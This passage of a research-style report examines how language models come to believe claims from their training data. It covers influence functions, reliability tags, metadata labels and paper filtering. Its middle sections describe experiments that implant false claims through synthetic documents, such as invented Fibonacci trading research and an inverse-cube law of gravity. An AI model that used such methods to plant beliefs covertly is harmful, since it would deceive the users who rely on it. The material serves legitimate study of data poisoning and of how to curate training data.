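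Even accurate grades would need a further test before a chatbot could use them to warn people about weak social science. Researchers could adapt Kurate to grade the papers that SCORE tried to replicate, using models trained before SCORE's results came out, and check whether papers with higher grades replicated more often.

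## Training experiments on how models come to believe documents

Researchers have recorded chatbots repeating the old kidney equation, national IQ figures and claims from retracted papers, but none of those studies showed which training documents the answers came from. To show that a paper caused a belief, a researcher could train two groups of models on the same text, except with the paper left out for one group, and compare their answers. Each group would need several models because chance in training can make two models answer differently even when they are trained on identical text.

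Researchers usually take a finished model, train it further on documents they have written for the experiment, and test what it then treats as true. Repeating the full training of a large model for every doubtful paper would be far too expensive.

### Rival explanations for one answer

If a model gives 1.212 as the multiplier for Black patients when estimating kidney function, the number shows which equation it comes from but not which document the model learned it from, because textbooks, laboratory manuals and online calculators all print that equation. Testing each possible source requires a separate comparison.

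| Possible cause of the assertion | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| The paper's own text | Train with and without the paper |
| Textbooks, news reports and websites that repeat the finding | Train with and without every account of it |
| Related text that never states the claim | Remove every statement of the claim and see whether the model still asserts it |
| Later training on sample conversations and ratings | Question the model before and after that stage |
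| The user's wording | Ask neutrally, then ask about the opposite claim |
| Retrieval | Turn search off |

A null result in the first comparison is easy to misread, because it would show only that the model did not need the paper's own text. Suppose a thousand documents report a finding, and any hundred of them would be enough to teach it to a model. Removing the original paper, or any other single document, would then change nothing, even though the documents together cause the belief. The paper may also be the reason the other 999 documents exist.

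Removing every account of a finding is harder, because many reword it and some mention it in half a sentence. A model might also work out the claim without any of these accounts. In *Taken out of context* (2023), models trained on descriptions of a chatbot, but no examples of its behaviour, went on to behave like that chatbot. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites another experiment in which models inferred a hidden value from hints scattered across many training documents. A model could similarly arrive at a generalisation about a social group from thousands of stories and comments that cite no research.

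### Tracing answers without retraining

Attribution methods look for the documents behind an answer without training a new model. The simplest method is to search the training data for the answer's wording. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's open models by finding passages that match parts of an answer word for word. A match shows that the model could have learned the wording from that document, but not that it would have answered differently without it. The search also misses documents that make the same claim in other words. Searching for a figure such as Sierra Leone's 45.07 might return dozens of ranking pages, with no basis for choosing among them.

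Influence functions try to estimate cause and effect. For any piece of text, the training algorithm can calculate a gradient, a list of how much to nudge each of the model's weights to make that text more probable. If a document's gradient points in roughly the same direction as the gradient for an answer, training on the document also makes the answer more probable. For one small training step, the effect is approximately:

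change in the answer's log-probability ≈ step size × (document gradient · answer gradient)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. In a model with only two weights, a document gradient of (0.2, −0.1) and an answer gradient of (3, 2) give 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, the answer's log-probability rises by 0.04, which would take its probability from 50% to about 52%. Full influence functions also account for how the rest of the training data would counteract the change.

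Influence scores are estimates of small changes, and large models require further approximations. When a thousand documents repeat a claim, the influence is also spread thinly among them. The scores are probably most useful for choosing which documents to remove in a real retraining experiment, which could be done on a small open model at a reasonable cost. Tying an assertion about a social group to particular papers would require such an experiment, because matching text or a high influence score doesn't establish that a document caused the assertion.

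### Arbitrary tags that signal reliability

Whether a model absorbs a claim may also depend on how accurate the same source is elsewhere in the training data. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this with sources that had no reputation in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They used Pythia, an open model from 2023 with 2.8 billion weights, and facts about 4,000 famous people.

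The researchers replaced most of the names with random aliases and used "definitions" to link aliases to people. In the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag that stands in for the word "define". The tags were also random strings, so the model could not have learned anything about them in pretraining.

In the first stage, the model trained on definitions linking aliases to people and, in separate documents, on questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition had one of two tags, and each tag covered 1,000 people. Definitions with the reliable tag matched the answers. For example, if one linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answer to what "xyz" did was "Queen". A definition with the unreliable tag might link "abc" to Socrates while the answers about "abc" described somebody else.

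In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, 320 with the reliable tag and 320 with the unreliable one. This time the training data included no questions or answers, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition could be trusted. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the named person's details, whichever tag the definition had, so a model that ignored the tags would have scored equally well on both.

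The model did better on the aliases with the reliable tag, a difference that Krasheninnikov and colleagues call small but significant. They say the model "internalized" those definitions more, meaning that it treated their content as true when answering related questions. It had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, so the difference was in how it used them. Similarly, a model can learn to recite a research paper's conclusion without relying on it elsewhere.

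The gap was larger when the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. But on that test the model did even better with definitions carrying a brand-new tag, though nothing in its training had shown that tag to be reliable, and the researchers could not explain why. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

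In other variations, the effect disappeared when each tag was right only half the time. It became noticeable in Pythia models with about a billion weights and grew with model size, and it also appeared in Llama 2. The effect generally required the person's name to come last in the definition.

In the variation most relevant to journals, the reliable tag marked true definitions for 95% of people and the unreliable tag marked false definitions for 95%. When asked who an alias referred to, the model relied more on the tag than on the facts. It learned false definitions with the reliable tag better than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the training data included answers that contradicted those false definitions and supported the true ones.

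### An illustration with two invented journals

Suppose a training corpus contains 100 papers from each of two invented journals, the *Eastmoor Journal* and the *Westmoor Journal*. Textbooks, survey tables and other papers in the corpus agree with 95 of Eastmoor's claims and contradict 95 of Westmoor's. Nobody has run this experiment.

Each journal then publishes a paper on a question that nothing else in the corpus addresses. The Eastmoor paper reports that left-handed people give more to charity, and the Westmoor paper reports that people from coastal towns do. If a model learns from journal names as Pythia did from the tags, it will be somewhat more likely to act on the Eastmoor claim regardless of the quality of either study, for example when a charity asks it whom to write to.

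Eastmoor's advantage comes from agreement with other text, whether or not its findings are right. If it publishes appealing findings that newspapers and textbooks repeat, its papers will be consistent with the rest of the corpus even if half of those findings would fail to replicate. If Westmoor specialises in replications and publishes mostly failures, its papers will contradict the original studies and all their retellings, so the model may learn to discount the journal that is correcting the record. Westmoor will begin to look reliable only when enough other documents accept its corrections.

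### Why the tags might work

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider three explanations. The simplest is that the model learned that one tag means "is" and the other means "isn't". They think this describes the result more than it explains it, because the second stage only trained the model to predict the definitions and did not reward it for changing its answers to fit the tags' meanings.

The lead author's online summary of *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* concludes that the model was probably not suppressing the unreliable definitions when it answered questions. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity did not find the pattern expected if the model stored both kinds of definition but had learned to retrieve only the reliable kind, although the effect was present in that setting.

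The remaining explanation uses the same idea as influence functions. During the first stage, the gradient of a reliably tagged definition may come to point the same way as the gradients of the matching answers. Training on a new definition with that tag would then also make the right answers more likely. Two measures of alignment supported this, but a third, the distance between the gradients, showed no effect or the reverse. The effect also weakened when the model processed more documents in each training step, as the theory predicts. The researchers still say they have no conclusive explanation.

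*Out-of-Context Abduction* describes this behaviour as inference to the best explanation. If the answers in the training data keep agreeing with one source, the hypothesis that the source is reliable explains the data well, and the model applies it to new statements. The paper cites *Taken out of context* as also finding that models prefer reliable sources.

The experiment differs greatly from ordinary pretraining. The researchers trained Pythia on the first-stage data 20 times and the second-stage data ten times, and every definition had a tag in the same place. In ordinary training data, a journal's name may appear once at the top of a 20-page paper, and the textbook that confirms or contradicts the paper may never mention the journal. The researchers list the toy data as a limitation and say the effect still needs to be reproduced with the kind of text real models learn from.

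### How researchers implant a false claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used more natural text and a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. They trained the model further on generated documents that state a chosen claim, a method called synthetic-document training. They implanted 24 false claims this way, usually one per copy of the model, and grouped the claims by how strongly they conflicted with what the model had already learned.

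| Kind of claim | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Contradicts some news reports |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts specialist knowledge |
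| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

For each claim, the researchers began with several paragraphs describing a world where it was true, including supporting evidence and consequences. A language model then proposed types of document, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, and specific ideas for each type. It wrote the documents and revised them, producing 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages, because models trained on the synthetic documents alone tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

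One of the claims, that traders unconsciously prefer prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, closely resembles a weak finding in behavioural science. The supporting account credits the discovery to 2018 research by an invented Dr Elena Marconi, and adds an analysis of 14 million trades and a brain-scan study. After training the model, the researchers asked it to improve a trading program without mentioning Marconi or Fibonacci. The model built its plan around the supposed effect and cited Marconi's research as the foundation. A model that had learned a real but unreplicated finding in the same way could base its advice to a manager or a teacher on that finding.

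The researchers also found that models typically came to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens, and that less plausible claims needed more. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as writing new ones. Paraphrases of a single account were enough to change a model's answers to direct questions, but documents written from many different prompts made the model much more likely to use the claim in indirectly related tasks. By analogy, retellings of a finding in textbooks, news stories and advice columns might affect a model's advice more than the same number of near-copies of the abstract.

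### Testing how deep the belief goes

Repeating a claim on request is weak evidence of belief, so Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model used the claim, defended it, and represented it internally as true.

To test whether models would use a false claim they had learned, the researchers set tasks where the claim mattered but wasn't mentioned. One model had learned that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a maintenance budget for a bakery, whose ovens would wear out sooner at the higher temperature. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one. The researchers left out ambiguous responses, so the reported rates cover only those that clearly fitted one claim.

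To test whether the model would defend the claim, the researchers told it that its recent training included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage based on the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four rounds. Most implanted beliefs survived these tests, and the models often defended them with details from the invented account. For Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of written reasoning made almost no difference, and the model changed sides while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

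Stating a claim in the prompt had a shallower effect. Models given a persuasive prompt also used the false claim in related tasks, but they often abandoned it when challenged. This fits the earlier finding that one supporting paragraph can make a model accept a psychology myth it would otherwise reject. A third method, editing the weights associated with particular facts, seldom produced a coherent belief.

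For the internal test, the researchers trained classifiers to distinguish true from false statements using the model's internal activity. A standard classifier labelled most implanted claims true and the facts they replaced false. The researchers then trained a tougher classifier on both true and false implanted claims, so it could not succeed just by detecting recent training. In a smaller Llama model, it identified most of the false claims but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. This does not prove that the model disbelieved the claims the classifier identified, because the classifier may have picked up on odd features of the synthetic documents, which used words expressing surprise unusually often.

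### Claims that resist training

Training was least effective at making models believe the egregious claims. The model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. A model that asserts a claim in one task and rejects it in another does not meet the definition of belief used here.

Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which claims a model would come to believe. Before training, they measured the probability the model gave the false option in a multiple-choice question. On most tests, that probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims in how well training instilled the belief. The model's verbal ratings of the claims' plausibility were less predictive.

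In several model families, larger models held the implanted beliefs at least as strongly as smaller ones. The method also worked very well on GPT-4.1, which the researchers trained on conversations instead of documents.

Most weakly validated findings about people would be closer to the example of the golfer than to that of the law of gravity. Ego depletion and power posing sound reasonable, which is partly why they became popular, and nothing in basic science rules them out. A claim about a social group may be even easier to implant if it matches a stereotype already common in the training text, although *Believe It or Not* does not test this.

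Slocum and colleagues tested whether credible sources made a claim more convincing. They rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all, and found no strong effect on belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. The result is compatible with the experiment with tags, because there the model first learned from thousands of answers that one tag went with right answers and the other with wrong ones, whereas Slocum and colleagues relied on whatever respect for institutions Llama had picked up in ordinary training. Having 40,000 documents make the same claim may also have left little room for famous names to increase belief.

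### Documents labelled as false

A more direct way to stop a model from believing a document is to state in the document that it is false. Slocum and colleagues began every synthetic document with a sentence saying that the document was meant to make language models believe something false. In a stronger version, they also summarized the invented account and identified which parts were untrue.

| What the researchers added | Form of the training text | Effect on plausible claims | Effect on egregious claims |
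|---|---|---|---|
| Short warning | Documents | Little or none | Weaker belief |
| Warning with the false parts identified | Documents | Little or none | Weaker belief |
| Warning | Conversations | None | Weaker belief |
| Instruction to pretend the claim is true | Documents | Weaker belief on one of the tests | No belief |
| Instruction to pretend the claim is true | Conversations | No belief | No belief |

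When the researchers showed the models a document with a warning label and asked whether it was trustworthy, the models easily identified it as untrustworthy. In training, they either did not use this ability or used it and absorbed the claim anyway. More conspicuous wording didn't help. A warning that described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan" also reduced belief only in the egregious claims.

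The result was different when the researchers trained the model on conversations that began with a hidden instruction to pretend. In that instruction, they described the invented account, labeled it false, and told the model to act as if it were true. When they tested the model without the instruction, it no longer asserted the claim. A similar instruction in ordinary documents reduced belief but did not block it for every kind of claim.

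Slocum and colleagues think the training probably changed how the model plays a role and not its usual truthful answers. A simpler possibility is that the model had less need to store the expected answers in its weights because it could find them in the instruction, which contained the whole false account. But this cannot be the full explanation, because the stronger warning also summarised the account and did not have this effect.

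Another team found the same problem with fiction. They trained models on documents with notes at the beginning and end stating that the content was fictional, but the models later identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. They then removed the notes and used a separate trained component to alter the gradients so that the models would learn to treat the same documents as fiction. This raised the figure to about 91%, and the effect lasted through further training that pushed the models back towards believing the claims.

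### From warnings to retraction notices

A retraction notice is also a label attached to a text that otherwise reads as true. These experiments suggest that a model could learn a retracted paper's claim even if every copy carried the notice and the model could explain what it meant. Gracia found that the peS2o collection seldom mentions the retractions of papers it contains, but adding the missing notices might help less than hoped, particularly for plausible claims.

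The training data in these experiments was much more one-sided than a real corpus, though, because half of the documents promoted the same claim. In the training mix for Olmo 3, the same 40,000 documents would make up about 0.0003% of the tokens, and a single retracted paper would make up far less. The claim also appeared at the end of training, so no later data could correct it. Nobody knows whether a warning would matter more or less when the claim appears only a few times among trillions of tokens.

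The warnings also lacked the explanation that good criticism gives. They said only that a claim was false, or at most which parts were false, while the rest of the document presented evidence for it. A careful retraction notice describes what went wrong, and articles about a failed replication may explain at length why the original result was misleading. Slocum and colleagues did not train models on a mixture of documents for and against a claim. Such a mixture could produce a different result, judging by how models handle psychology myths.

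The model also had no earlier training on what the warnings meant for other text. Pythia learned to discount definitions with a meaningless tag because they kept disagreeing with the answers. If a model were trained on many documents with retraction notices, and many others showing that the retracted claims were wrong, it might learn to discount retracted claims too. This would require consistent labels throughout training. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe the models trained so far with labels, such as web addresses, as small proofs of concept.

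## Filtering and labelling papers before training

Developers who want a model to repeat fewer weak findings can exclude or label papers before training. Developers already filter scholarly text heavily, but their published rules mostly concern language, length and readability, and none cover whether a finding has replicated.

### How developers choose papers now

The open collection peS2o, which supplied Dolma's scientific papers, is based on a larger database, S2ORC. *S2ORC* (2019) describes removing entries with no title, no authors, fewer than 100 characters of text or a main language other than English. According to *The Common Pile v0.1*, peS2o also leaves out papers with incorrect metadata or scanning errors. Soldaini and colleagues used peS2o almost unchanged in Dolma, adding little more than a rule against text that repeats the same sequence over 100 times.

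Newer corpora have similar rules. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a collection of scientific books and papers called Darwin-Science, and *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) describes a biomedical corpus that also accepts psychology and sociology.

| Corpus | Main rules for keeping a paper |
|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | English, little spam, no more than 30% tables or 20% numbers, no sensitive personal data |
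| *K2-V2*, papers from S2ORC | Has a title and an abstract, mostly English, enough text |
| Darwin-Science | At least 8 kilobytes, English, few garbled characters, some educational value |
| Biomedical corpus in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* | English, a licence that allows commercial use, a relevant field, at least 500 characters |

Searches found no pretraining corpus from 2025 or 2026 whose documentation describes selecting papers by citations, journal or retraction status. Developers of proprietary models may do this privately.

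Some of these rules could remove corrections. A retraction notice may be only a few sentences long, so it could fall below a 500-character minimum, which is about 80 words. Notices often have no abstract, so K2-V2's rule would exclude them. A developer can therefore keep a retracted paper and unintentionally discard its notice.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to checking papers' evidence, in *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*. They had a language model score arXiv papers from 1 to 10 for qualities that included scientific rigour, support for the claims, novelty and fluent writing. About 356,000 papers scored 8 or more, and the team used a selection of these to write sample tasks for a late stage of training. For the much larger pretraining set of 1.8 million papers, a small model removed only clearly defective papers.

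A high score of this kind may be weak evidence that a finding is sound. GPT-4o mini gave good marks to most of the prominent retracted papers that Thelwall and his colleagues tested it on. Rewarding novelty could also favour surprising results, which are less likely to be true in the first place. The method covers little research on people, since economics supplied only about 2,600 of the roughly 218,000 papers selected and psychology is not one of arXiv's subject groups. Xu and colleagues also excluded errata, which are published corrections to papers.

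### What quality classifiers reward

Most retellings of well-known studies are probably on web pages, which developers often select with a quality classifier, a small program that scores each page. The developers of FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational web pages, trained their classifier on 450,000 pages that Llama 3 had scored from 0 (not educational) to 5 (highly educational), according to *URLs Help, Topics Guide* by Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025). A well-organised lesson on ego depletion could score highly whether or not it mentioned the failed replications.

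*Olmo 3* trained its classifier on examples of good text, including chatbot conversations and answers from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, and used 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text as negative examples. The developers then repeated high-scoring pages in the training data more often than others. A friendly article about power posing probably looks more like the good examples than a technical report of a failed replication, so this method could increase the article's influence.

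Soldaini and colleagues consider "quality filter" a misleading term. They point out that developers' criteria for selecting text are "inherently ideological" and that readers may take "quality" to mean that the text is informative.

### Filtering by citations

Citation counts are easy to obtain, but they may be a poor guide to which papers are sound. In 2021 the economists Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy reported that papers that failed to replicate had more citations than papers that replicated, and that the gap remained after the failures became public. They used data from three replication projects, which covered psychology, economics, and social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. They suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, and interesting results attract citations.

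The three projects covered fewer than 150 papers, so a few very popular ones could account for much of the gap. Citations to retracted papers are just as uneven. Gracia counted 2,210 citations to 397 retracted papers from works published at least a year after the retraction, 637 of them to a single paper. Even if the true gap is smaller, a high citation count is poor evidence that a finding is sound. Critics cite the papers they criticise, so every published failure to replicate a finding adds to the original paper's citation count.

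For *Four Shades of Life Sciences* (2025), a dataset for training a disinformation detector, the developers used citations as a sign of scientific quality and kept only papers in the top 10% by citation count. After comparing these with papers chosen regardless of citations, they concluded that they could add less-cited papers on topics where the rule left too few. In a pretraining corpus, the same rule would probably keep the famous early papers on ego depletion and drop many later ones that question them, especially recent papers that have had little time to be cited.

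### Filtering by journal

*Galactica* (2022) reports that Meta excluded papers from journals with a low impact factor when selecting full-text papers from Semantic Scholar for its scientific language model. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its recent articles receive in a year, so this filtered whole journals by citations. Typical citation rates vary between fields, so a single cut-off would remove more research from fields where researchers cite one another less.

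Replication rates seem to differ between journals. In the projects that Nosek and his colleagues reviewed, experiments from *Nature* and *Science* replicated more often than findings from three psychology journals. But this comparison combines separate projects with different methods and includes only 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*.

SCORE used the same approach across many journals, which makes its results easier to compare. However, it tried to replicate 164 papers from a pool of 54 journals, or about three per journal. If half of a journal's papers would replicate, a random sample of three would contain only successes or only failures 25% of the time. SCORE's rates for whole fields use more papers, but a filter based on them would favour education over economics regardless of how good each study was.

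A journal's prestige is also weak evidence that an individual paper is sound. Wakefield's paper on vaccines appeared in *The Lancet*, one of the best-known medical journals, and would have passed almost any filter based on journal prestige.

### Filtering by retraction status

A retraction is stronger evidence against a paper than a low citation count or an obscure journal, and public databases list retractions. But retractions are rare. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) reports 49,721 retracted papers in the Retraction Watch database as of 2024 and uses a separate database of about 210 million publications. On those figures, journals have retracted about 0.02% of publications. peS2o contains about 12,200 retracted papers, or about 0.03% of the collection.

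A developer could remove most of the retracted papers in peS2o with few mistakes. Gracia searched the dataset for the titles and years of retracted papers and found 12,651 matches. Of the 150 he checked, 145 were correct. At that rate, deleting every match would wrongly remove about 420 documents, some of which would be other versions of the retracted work.

Deleting a retracted paper does not always remove a false claim. Retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% of the matches, fake-paper businesses or manipulated peer review for 22%, and falsified or invented data for 7%. They cited plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%, and in these cases the finding may be correct. A notice can give several reasons, so these groups overlap. Removing a plagiarised paper loses little information, however, because the original may still be in the corpus.

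Filtering out retracted papers is worthwhile because it takes little effort and a few of these papers are very prominent. But even a perfect filter would leave most weak findings in the corpus, because journals never retracted them.

### What a better filter could achieve

Suppose a developer has 1,000 papers and half of them report findings that would replicate. A filter keeps 70% of those papers and 50% of the others. The developer is left with 350 good papers and 250 bad ones:

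350 / (350 + 250) = 58%

The share of findings that replicate has risen from 50% to 58%. The developer has lost 150 good papers to achieve this and still has 250 bad ones. The general rule is easier to write with odds:

odds after filtering = odds before × (share of good papers kept / share of bad papers kept)

Here, the odds that a kept paper is good rise from 1:1 to 1.4:1. For 80% of the kept papers to be good, which is odds of 4:1, the filter would have to keep good papers at four times the rate of bad ones. If it still kept 70% of the good papers, it could keep only 17.5% of the bad ones.

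The automated forecasts in the Center for Open Science's competition are much weaker than that. In the second round, 55% of all claims replicated, compared with 33% of the fifth that teams rated lowest. Removing that fifth would have left:

(0.55 − 0.2 × 0.33) / 0.8 = 0.605, or about 60%

In the third round, which used claims from another project, the same step would have raised the rate from 46% to 50%. Keeping only the top-rated fifth of papers would have raised it much further in both rounds, but would have discarded the other four-fifths.

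Filtering papers might improve a model's answers less than you would expect from these percentages, because it does not affect web pages, which make up most of the Olmo 3 training mix. If the filter removes a paper but a hundred articles about it remain, the model can still learn the finding from those.

### What filtering loses

The 150 good papers in the example contain findings that a user might ask about. Even a finding that later failed to replicate is worth including, because a model with no training text about ego depletion could not explain why psychologists once accepted it or why many now doubt it.

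Filters may also remove papers that refute weak studies. A failed replication usually reports no clear effect, but SCORE tested only positive results. A filter trained on SCORE's outcomes would therefore have no null results to learn from, and might score a careful failed replication as a weak paper. If the corpus lost both the original study and its refutation, popular articles would become the model's main source on the subject. Models seem to reject famous myths partly because so much of their training text refutes them, so removing refutations could make their answers worse.

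A filter that requires high statistical power would remove much of the research on small minorities, because researchers who study them often can't recruit many participants. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 papers concern such groups, and the filter keeps 20% of those papers and 60% of the rest. That would leave 20 papers on small minorities and 540 others, reducing their share of the papers from 10% to 3.6%. The model might then answer questions about these groups from research on other people, or from stereotypes elsewhere in the corpus.

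Regional research faces a similar problem. Most of the corpora above accept only papers that are entirely or mostly in English, which excludes journals in other languages. Using impact factors would put regional research at a further disadvantage if researchers cited local journals less often. A finding from one country may not hold in another. For example, the American race multiplier for kidney function did not hold in Britain, and a model can explain the difference only if its training data includes research from both countries.

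### Web addresses as labels

A developer who labels a paper instead of removing it keeps its content in the training data and gives the model information about the paper's status. Searches found no large training run that used replication or retraction labels, but several teams have tested simpler labels.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, placed each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text during the first 90% of training. The model used the domain as context but did not have to predict it. They left the domains out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. The method is called MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown".

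They compared models with 1.6 billion weights on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The questions did not include web addresses.

| Training method | Training tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| Standard, with documents that a quality classifier preferred | 160 billion | 56.0 |
| Standard, with more data | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| MeCo | 160 billion | 56.7 |
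| MeCo with a random code for each address | 160 billion | 56.7 |
| Addresses throughout training | 160 billion | 50.3 |

MeCo needed 33% less data than standard training to reach the same average score. Models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters also improved, though the team had the resources for only one training run per experiment. The stage without addresses matters because, as the last row shows, a model trained only with addresses did much worse without one.

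Random codes worked as well as real addresses, so the model did not need to understand the names. Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels help by grouping documents from the same source. They suggest that the model may learn which groups are most useful and prioritise them, or may form a better-organised picture of the corpus without learning anything about quality. The result with random codes fits both explanations, because a model could still learn that documents with a particular code are reliable, much as Pythia did with arbitrary tags.

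In another test, the team put a web address before each question. On questions about everyday knowledge, the model scored 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with 4chan's. It had evidently learned to associate addresses with different kinds of text. But a trivia site contains short factual answers, so the difference may reflect the site's format rather than its reliability.

One of the ten tests was TruthfulQA, which includes the questions about ego depletion and power posing. The MeCo model scored 38.5 and the standard model 35.2. That difference could easily be chance, because each method had only one training run and the test has only a few hundred questions. The scores also cover the whole test, so they do not show whether the answers about failed findings improved.

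Even if a model learns which web addresses are reliable, it can infer little about a single paper from its address. *Nature* and *Scientific Reports*, a much larger and less selective journal, both publish at nature.com, and a retracted paper usually keeps its original address. A developer would need a label for each paper to tell them apart.

### Why quality scores may not have helped

Fan and colleagues compared different kinds of label in models with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They labelled 90% of the text and mixed in the unlabelled 10% throughout training. They also tried MeCo's order, with the unlabelled text at the end. The scores below are averages over nine tests with no labels in the prompts.

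| Label during training | Score with no worked examples in the prompt | Score with five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Educational quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Web address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |
| MeCo | 46.2 | 46.7 |

Only web addresses sped up training. When the prompt included five worked examples, the model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the standard model trained on 100 billion. With no worked examples, it had almost no advantage. Adding a quality score removed the benefit. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce MeCo's improvement, and they think this may be because the data, models and testing software were different.

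The poor result for quality scores may not extend to labels for the strength of a paper's evidence. A classifier calculates the educational score from the text, so the score may add little to what the model could work out by reading on. FineWeb-Edu also contains only pages already selected for educational value, so their scores vary less. A retraction or a failed replication happens after publication, and nothing in the original paper reveals it, so a label for it would, like a web address, give the model information that it couldn't get from the text.

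### Labels and short prompts

Labels can also make a model worse. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using artificial languages so that they knew exactly what each label meant. Each training text followed one of 32 sets of grammar rules, and about half of the texts had labels. A full label had five parts that together identified the set of rules. The researchers then gave the models the beginning of a new, unlabelled text and checked whether they completed it grammatically.

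| Symbols in the prompt | No labels in training | Three parts of the label | Full label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |

Given only five symbols, the models trained with detailed labels could no longer identify which rules applied, because they had relied on the label and had not learned to infer the rules from a short passage. With longer prompts, they matched the model trained without labels, and the one trained with three parts of the label did slightly better. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that addresses helped only when the prompt included worked examples.

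People often ask chatbots short questions, so a model trained with paper labels might have the same problem. A user who asks whether power posing works doesn't indicate whether the answer should follow the original study or the later evidence. However, artificial grammars are far simpler than real text, and Higuchi and colleagues did not end training with an unlabelled stage. Commercial chatbots are also trained further on conversations, and Gao and colleagues did not study how labels interact with that stage.

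### Labels in a prompt

Models use labels much more easily when the labels are in the prompt. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages, mostly from European Union law, and asked which version applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each version had a date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, they chose correctly 93% of the time. The four larger models were right at least 99% of the time, while the smallest, Mistral 7B, was right only 65% of the time.

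The test was easy because the label practically gave the answer. It still suggests that a search product should pass a paper's retraction status to the model along with the text. Gracia recommends adding the same information to training datasets, but did not test whether this would help. The experiments by Slocum and colleagues give reason to doubt that it would, because their models learned plausible claims from documents that opened with a warning.

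### An experiment on trust in findings

The studies of web addresses and quality scores measured general performance. To test whether labels change which findings a model relies on, researchers could invent 800 findings about fictional groups, so that no model could have already learned them. They would write many differently worded papers on each finding, then randomly label half the findings "replicated" and the other half "failed to replicate". Randomizing the labels would ensure that the two halves did not differ systematically in plausibility or writing style.

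For 200 of the findings, the corpus would also include later articles that agreed with the label, either by relying on the finding or by explaining why it was wrong. The model could learn from these what the labels mean. For the other 600, the corpus would include only the papers and their labels, and the researchers would test the model only on these findings. They would mix all the documents into ordinary text, train a small model from scratch, and leave out the labels in the last stage of training, as in MeCo.

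Other models would train on the same papers with no labels, with labels that changed at random from copy to copy, or with the papers labelled as failures removed. Each version would need several training runs. The researchers would then ask each model about every finding without showing its label. They would use short and long prompts, ask about the opposite claim, and ask for advice where the finding mattered but the prompt did not mention it.

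If a model endorsed 80% of the replicated findings and 78% of the failed ones, the labels would have had almost no effect. Rates of 80% and 40% would show that the model had learned to trust the findings differently. Rates of 45% and 40% would mostly show general scepticism, which would also make the model reject sound research. With 300 findings in each group, the standard error of a difference between 80% and 70% would be:

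√(0.8 × 0.2 / 300 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 300) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

A gap of ten points would therefore be fairly easy to detect, provided it appeared in every training run.

The researchers could then make the corpus more realistic by adding unlabelled news articles that repeat the failed findings, first one for each labelled paper, then ten, then a hundred. This would show how many retellings it takes to cancel a label's effect. They could also mislabel some papers, because real labels would contain mistakes. Few papers have a replication result, so developers would have to label most of the others with forecasts or with grades from a system such as Kurate, whose accuracy nobody has yet tested.
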